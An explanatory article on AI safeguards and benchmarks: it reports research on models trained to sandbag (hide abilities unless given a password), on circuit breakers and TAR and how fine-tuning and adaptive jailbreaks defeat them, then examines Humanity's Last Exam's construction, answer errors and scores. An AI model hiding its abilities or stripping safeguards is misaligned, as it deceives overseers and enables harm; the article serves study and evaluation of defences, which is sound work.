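Newer research offers some support for circuit breakers. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), researchers trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover it. One technique recovered 99% of the ability from a model with a plain password lock but none from a model with circuit breakers. No other technique tested on the circuit-breaker model, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19%. These techniques apply the same change to every input. According to the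 paper, stronger attacks tailored to each input do break circuit breakers.

### TAR: training a safeguard to survive fine-tuning

A few steps of fine-tuning can often remove an open-weight model's refusals. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that circuit breakers don't solve this problem. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 84.8% of the time against Llama 3 with circuit breakers and 72.5% of the time against the ordinary version. The password experiment gave a more favourable result, but it measured a hidden ability rather than willingness to answer harmful requests.

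TAR prepares a model for such attacks by simulating them during training. The developer first applies an ordinary safeguard, such as an unlearning method similar to RMU. Training then alternates between two loops:

1. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker takes the current weights θ and fine-tunes them for 64 steps to undo the safeguard. The result is a new set of weights, attack(θ).
2. In the outer loop, the developer measures how well the attacked model handles hazardous text and changes the original weights θ so that the next attack will work less well.

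The outer loop runs 750 times for hazardous knowledge and draws on several kinds of attack. Its goal is to find the weights that minimise

λ_TR · E[*L*_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · *L*_retain(θ)

where E is the average over simulated attacks and the two λs set how much each term counts. The first term is small if the safeguard still works after the attack. The second preserves ordinary ability: it penalises the model for predicting harmless text badly or for changing its activations on that text.

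Tracing how every weight affects the outcome of 64 training steps may not be feasible, so Tamirisa and colleagues treat the attack as adding a fixed shift Δ to the weights θ, or attack(θ) = θ + Δ. They calculate which change would improve the safeguard at the attacked weights and make that change to θ.

For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues use an *L*_TR that rewards high entropy, meaning that the attacked model spreads its predictions over many possible next words rather than settling on the right one. This eventually held back the simulated attacker throughout the attack. When *L*_TR instead rewarded making the attacker's own training loss as large as possible, the model learned to make that loss explode in the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered.

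They tested the result on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows accuracy on WMDP, where guessing scores 25%, and on MMLU questions outside the restricted subject.

| Subject | WMDP, no defence | WMDP, RMU after attacks | WMDP, TAR after attacks | MMLU, no defence | MMLU, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
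| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

On average, TAR kept scores on hazardous knowledge much closer to chance than RMU did. But it lowered general knowledge scores by 10.6 points, far more than circuit breakers or RMU did, and probably too much for a company that competes on its models' ability. A second version of TAR, designed to protect refusals, was less successful. More than 60% of jailbreaks still worked after fine-tuning.

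### The re-evaluation of TAR

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated three of the original biology attacks with the original code, running each five times with different random seeds. The published results fell within the range they observed. But a real attacker can keep the best run, and the best run of each attack brought WMDP accuracy above 60%, close to the level of the unprotected model.

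Averaging the results also made a known weakness hard to see. An early version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to 28 attacks and up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Two of those attacks used a common form of fine-tuning that needs little computing power, and they largely broke the safeguard, as Tamirisa and colleagues had reported. These two failures barely affected the average across all 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on a single approach using the same dataset.

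Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the retain set, which should contain none of the restricted knowledge, and its WMDP score largely recovered. So the knowledge must still have been in the weights, as with RMU. The researchers suspect that TAR works partly by making the first steps of an attacker's training unstable. They also found that the updated TAR model was overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

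These findings are hard to dispute because they come from testing the released model against the kind of attack TAR was built to resist. The revised TAR paper cites the critique, thanks several of its authors for discussions, and describes resistance to "hundreds of steps" of fine-tuning rather than thousands. It still presents TAR as evidence that progress is possible, which is fair because some of the original attacks often fail against TAR, while nearly all of them defeated most earlier safeguards.

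### Stop every attacker, or make attacks expensive?

Much of the disagreement is about what a defence is for. Nasr and colleagues follow the standard in computer security, where a defence counts as robust only if the strongest attackers cannot reliably get past it. They deliberately ignore what resources an attack requires, and don't regard a defence as secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. Circuit breakers and TAR have both failed by that standard.

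Qi and colleagues allow a weaker standard if developers state it, and they compare this to how safes are rated. A TL-15 label certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but doesn't guarantee that the safe is impossible to open. A similar label for a language model would list the attacks it covers and include the worst result as well as the average, with repeated runs.

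Nobody has yet produced such a rating for circuit breakers. Li and colleagues found that successful human attacks on them took 13.9 minutes on average, but did not report a time for an undefended model, so it is unclear how much of that time the defence added. Attack success rates can't be used to work this out, because they measure how often attackers succeed and not how much effort they need.

Making attacks harder helps more when a company runs its own model, because it can watch for repeated attempts and suspend the account, so each extra minute gives it a better chance of catching the attacker. With an open-weight model, nobody is watching, and one person who removes the safeguard can share the modified model with everyone else. TAR therefore has to meet a higher standard than circuit breakers in a hosted chatbot, and it also reduces the model's abilities more.

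### Protecting models in 2026

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that studies still find no single best jailbreak defence, and it tests combinations of defences at different stages between the user's prompt and the final answer. For a hosted model, these can include filters on inputs and outputs as well as training the model itself. Nasr and colleagues got past several filters, even when the filters were combined, though they accept that filters stop less sophisticated attackers.

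Activation-based methods can serve as one of the layers of defence. Zou and colleagues also tried a small classifier that reads the activations and stops the answer when it detects harm. At about the same rate of unnecessary refusals, attacks on Llama 3 succeeded 6.8% of the time on average with the classifier, compared with 3.1% with circuit breakers in the same five tests. But the attackers did not know about the classifier, and later attacks have defeated leading defences of this kind. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) breaks and rebuilds one activation-based defence, and treats testing against adaptive attackers as a condition for any credible safety claim.

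Developers of open-weight models have fewer options, because users can switch off any filter or monitor that is not part of the weights. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that leading developers rigorously tested what their models could do with their safeguards removed. *TamperBench* (2026) now provides a shared test for tampering, much as HarmBench did for jailbreaks, and covers 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering. Even a safeguard that survives fine-tuning may not be enough. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or activations with far fewer resources, without changing the weights.

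## Does Humanity's Last Exam measure expert knowledge?

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) tests general academic ability, unlike HarmBench and WMDP, which test for particular dangers. Leading models had scored above 90% on MMLU, the older 57-subject exam, so it no longer distinguished well between them. According to Wikipedia's article on HLE, Hendrycks got the idea for a harder test from a conversation with Elon Musk, who thought the existing ones were too easy. CAIS built it with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. Phan was one of four project leads and built both the website where experts submitted questions and the system behind it.

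### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

Nearly 1,000 specialists from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes: $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the Nature version of that paper, describes how the questions were selected. The team first tested each question on several leading models, including GPT-4o and o1. A question without answer choices passed only if every model failed it, while a multiple-choice question could pass even if one model answered correctly, because that model might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped the contributors improve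 these, which left 6,000 candidates. Organisers and expert reviewers then picked the final set.

The public set shrank from 3,000 questions in an early preprint by Phan and colleagues to 2,700 in a later version described on Scale's leaderboard page. The team then paid outsiders to report errors, removed questions that were easy to answer with a web search, and settled on 2,500 in April 2025.

About 24% of the questions are multiple choice, with at least five options, and the rest require a short exact answer. Around 14% include an image. One question is about the number of paired tendons that a small bone in a hummingbird supports, and another requires a translation of an inscription on a Roman tombstone. The rules exclude open-ended questions and anything related to weapons of mass destruction.

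Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, biology and medicine 11%, computer science and AI 10%, chemistry 7% and engineering 4%. Physics makes up 9%, the humanities and social sciences together 9%, and a mixed category the remaining 9%. The overall score therefore depends heavily on mathematics. A model that gained 20 points only in mathematics would gain about 8 points overall.

The organisers also keep a set of questions private. If a model did much better on the public questions than on the private ones, that would suggest its developer had trained it on the public answers. But Scale's page gives no results for the private set, so outsiders can't make this comparison.

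### Confidence in wrong answers

HLE also measures calibration, by asking each model how confident it is in its answer, from 0% to 100%. To calculate the calibration error, one groups answers by stated confidence. If group *b* contains *n_b* of the *N* answers, with average confidence *c_b* and accuracy *p_b*, then

Calibration error = √( Σ (*n_b*/*N*) · (*p_b* − *c_b*)² )

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 90% confident on 60 of them and gets 12 right, or 20%. It is 50% confident on the other 40 and gets 8 right, also 20%. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.7 and 0.3, so the calibration error is √(0.6 × 0.49 + 0.4 × 0.09), or about 57%.

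GPT-4o had a calibration error of 89% on HLE, which means that it was usually very confident and almost always wrong. GPT-5's calibration error was 50%. Part of that drop came from higher accuracy, because a model whose confidence is always 90% becomes better calibrated as it gets more answers right. But going from 3% to 25% accuracy would only reduce such a model's error from 87% to 65%, so GPT-5's confidence must also have been lower than GPT-4o's.

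The selection process makes the early figures look worse than they would on an ordinary exam. A model that is right on 90% of the questions it answers with 90% confidence is well calibrated, but it will look very overconfident if it is scored only on the ones it got wrong. The models used for filtering had this disadvantage. Their calibration errors are evidence that they fail to identify questions beyond their ability, but don't measure how far to trust them in everyday use.

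### What a high score would mean

Phan and colleagues argue that the exam gives scientists and policymakers a common reference point, and Phan later made the same argument to VnExpress. The case for this is fairly strong because the questions are public, a program can grade the answers, and the exam covers over a hundred subjects. An official can use it to check whether models are improving without relying on the demonstrations a company chooses to show.

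"Humanity's Last Exam" states that a high score on the benchmark (HLE) would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions with verifiable answers, but would not by itself show that a model can do research on its own or has general intelligence. Research includes choosing a question and noticing that an approach has failed, and HLE tests neither. The preprint calls HLE "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind", while the Nature version drops "final" and mostly uses the abbreviation instead of the full name.

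It is also unclear whether the exam measures many kinds of expertise or one general ability. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) looks for patterns in which of the text-only multiple-choice questions 29 models got right. If the subject scores measured separate skills, success on one chemistry question should predict success on other chemistry questions better than it predicts success on history questions. There was little sign of this, as subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variation in the main patterns and a single general factor dominated.

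This resembles the finding in *Safetywashing* that one score captures most of the differences between models. It is a reason to ignore claims based on HLE subscores that a model is "better at chemistry than at physics", at least for multiple-choice questions. It doesn't show that the questions require no specialist knowledge, since larger models tend to know more about every subject.

Performance on difficult questions is also a poor guide to a model's reliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to succeed every time, across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a task, their average fell to 85.8%. HLE's headline accuracy doesn't measure this inconsistency.

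### How many answers are wrong?

In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, audited the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It concluded that 29 ± 3.7% of the answers conflicted with published research. One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element. Physicists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms.

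The Nature paper gives lower figures. The organisers recruited students from top US universities to solve samples of 200 questions. Any disagreement went back and forth among the students, the question's author and the organisers until they reached consensus. After two rounds, with a clean-up in between, the organisers estimated an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public set. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions found about 18%. If one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, that figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result.

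Much of the gap therefore comes from how the two groups counted. The organisers have a good argument for using several reviewers, because in some cases only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter. They add that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which a literature search may not be able to confirm. But this second defence is in tension with the paper's claim that every answer is "unambiguous and easily verifiable". If outside experts can't check an answer, a model's failure to give it is weak evidence that the model lacks knowledge.

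The team probably made the problem worse by selecting questions that models got "wrong". Suppose people submit 1,000 questions and 50 of the official answers are wrong. If the models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, 190 of those remain. Nearly all of the 50 flawed ones remain too, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. The share of flawed questions rises from 5% to about 21%. These numbers are hypothetical, but any such filter will have this effect. Human review was supposed to catch such errors, yet the organisers did not expect reviewers to verify every solution in full.

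Later checks support the critics' general point. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions that require several steps of reasoning and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. In *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues reviewed the whole exam with outside experts, in-house experts and AI models. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

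More than 668 questions are sound, because many of the revisions changed only the explanation, which has no effect on a model's score. GPT-5.2's score rose by 38 points on the text-only questions where Zhai and colleagues changed the problem or the answer, and by 10 points on the full text-only set. Those questions must make up about a quarter of the set, and the figures for most of the other models imply the same.

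Even a quarter may overstate the errors, since some changes only fixed notation. Zhai and colleagues also used models to flag questions where the models disagreed with the official answer, so they were more likely to find mistakes that had lowered the models' scores than mistakes that had raised them. They work for Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested, though scores rose by similar amounts for competitors' models.

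### The highest meaningful score

If a share *e* of the official answers is wrong, a model's score is roughly

Score = (1 − *e*) · *a* + *e* · *m*

where *a* is its accuracy on the sound questions and *m* is how often it happens to give the same wrong answer as the official key. A perfect model has *a* = 1 and *m* = 0. With *e* = 0.154, it would score 84.6%. A model that scored 55% would be getting about 65% of the sound questions right.

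Scores well above 85% would then suggest that a model had seen the answers, because that is the easiest way to match wrong ones. At an error rate of 29%, a model that answered every question correctly would score 71%, though FutureHouse's 29% figure applies only to chemistry and biology.

However, 15.4% is a rate of disagreement. The question's author or the reviewer may be wrong, or they may have understood the question differently. Zhai and colleagues describe a question about speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects each word. The question asks how often the second model accepts the draft when both models are identical. The original answer was slightly less than always, because of small rounding differences in the hardware. The revised answer is always, which is correct in theory, but an engineer could reasonably defend the original.

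Experts can also agree on a wrong answer, so the true error rate could be higher or lower than 15.4%. An estimate from 200 questions also has a margin of error of about plus or minus five points. The ceiling on scores for the whole exam is probably between 75% and 90%, a range that can't be narrowed much until specialists settle the disputed questions.

### Scores since launch and the 50% forecast

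The table gives results from runs without web search or other tools. Text-only scores leave out the questions with images, so they aren't strictly comparable with scores on the whole exam.

| Model | Score | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | All |
| o1 | 8.0% | All |
| o3-mini (high) | 13.4% | Text only |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | All |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | All |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | Text only |
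| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | Text only |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46.1% | All |
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.5% | Text only |

The first scores were low partly because the team had removed most of the questions those models could answer. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes near zero mean little, but the later rise is much too large for that warning to apply. Some of the rise may come from developers training on the public questions. Results on the private set could reveal this if anyone published them.

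The Claude Fable 5 score comes from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, which ran the model with Claude Opus 4.8 as a fallback. On Scale's leaderboard in late November, the top score was 54.8% (± 1.9 points). The next five models scored between 44.3% and 46.5%, too close to rank confidently. Sharma and colleagues had likewise suggested that the multiple-choice questions might not separate the strongest models well.

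In the preprint, Phan and colleagues wrote that models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025, but models without tools did not. In Zhai and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 40.4% on the text-only questions and 48.2% with the corrected questions and answers. In early 2026, *Watson & Holmes* (2026) reported a top score of about 38% on the public leaderboard.

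A model's score with tools depends on which questions are counted. In July 2025 Musk's company xAI reported that Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several copies of a model together and can search the web and write code, scored 50.7% on the text-only questions but 44.4% on the whole exam. A search tool also changes what the exam measures, because a model can look up facts or find the exam's answers online.

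The forecast's wording, "could plausibly", is too loose to be proved wrong, but it was a good guide to the pace of progress. It was months early for models without tools and roughly right for models with tools. The Nature version, published after the deadline, omits the forecast.

### HLE-Rolling and HLE-Diamond

The organisers promised a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, for when models approach the highest score that errors in the original allow. CAIS kept that promise on 17 September 2026, when it released an updated version after a year of corrections from its staff and outside experts. It also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the private set.

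The corrections make the exam more accurate, but the replacements make scores harder to compare over time. A newer model could score lower on the new version than an older model did on the original only because the questions are harder. Tracking progress therefore requires running old and new models on the same version. Moving private questions into the public set also leaves fewer private questions for detecting overfitting.

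Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* also lists the original HLE as a legacy test and instead uses HLE-Diamond for 10% of its main index. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge, which models answer in their own words without tools. Dropping multiple choice removes most lucky guesses, and the even split lets readers see whether a model is gaining knowledge or getting better at reasoning.

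### Two tests closer to practice

A forecasting bot shows how a good score can mislead. In September 2024, Phan and his CAIS colleagues released FiveThirtyNine, which they called superhuman. It used GPT-4o and web searches to estimate the probability of future events. On 177 past questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, it was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 87.0% for the site's crowd of human forecasters, a difference of about one question. The researcher Danny Halawi objected that information from after the events had leaked into the test through GPT-4o's training data and the searches. The team had limited its searches by date, but date filters are unreliable because people edit web pages after publishing them. When Halawi tested the bot on 324 newer questions, its Brier score was 0.195, clearly worse than the crowd's 0.141. That result contradicts the claim of superhuman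 forecasting, although a bot that comes fairly close to a crowd of experienced forecasters could still be useful.

The Remote Labor Index, which CAIS and Scale AI published in October 2025, tests whether AI agents can do work that people pay for. Its 240 real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis, had taken professionals about 29 hours and cost over $600 on average. Human graders compare the agent's work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. At launch, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7%, although it could already answer a quarter of the questions on HLE. Those agents are now more than a year old, so the figures are weak evidence of what current models can do. But the gap between GPT-5's two scores supports the HLE paper's warning, since a model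 that could answer many expert questions could finish almost none of the paid projects.
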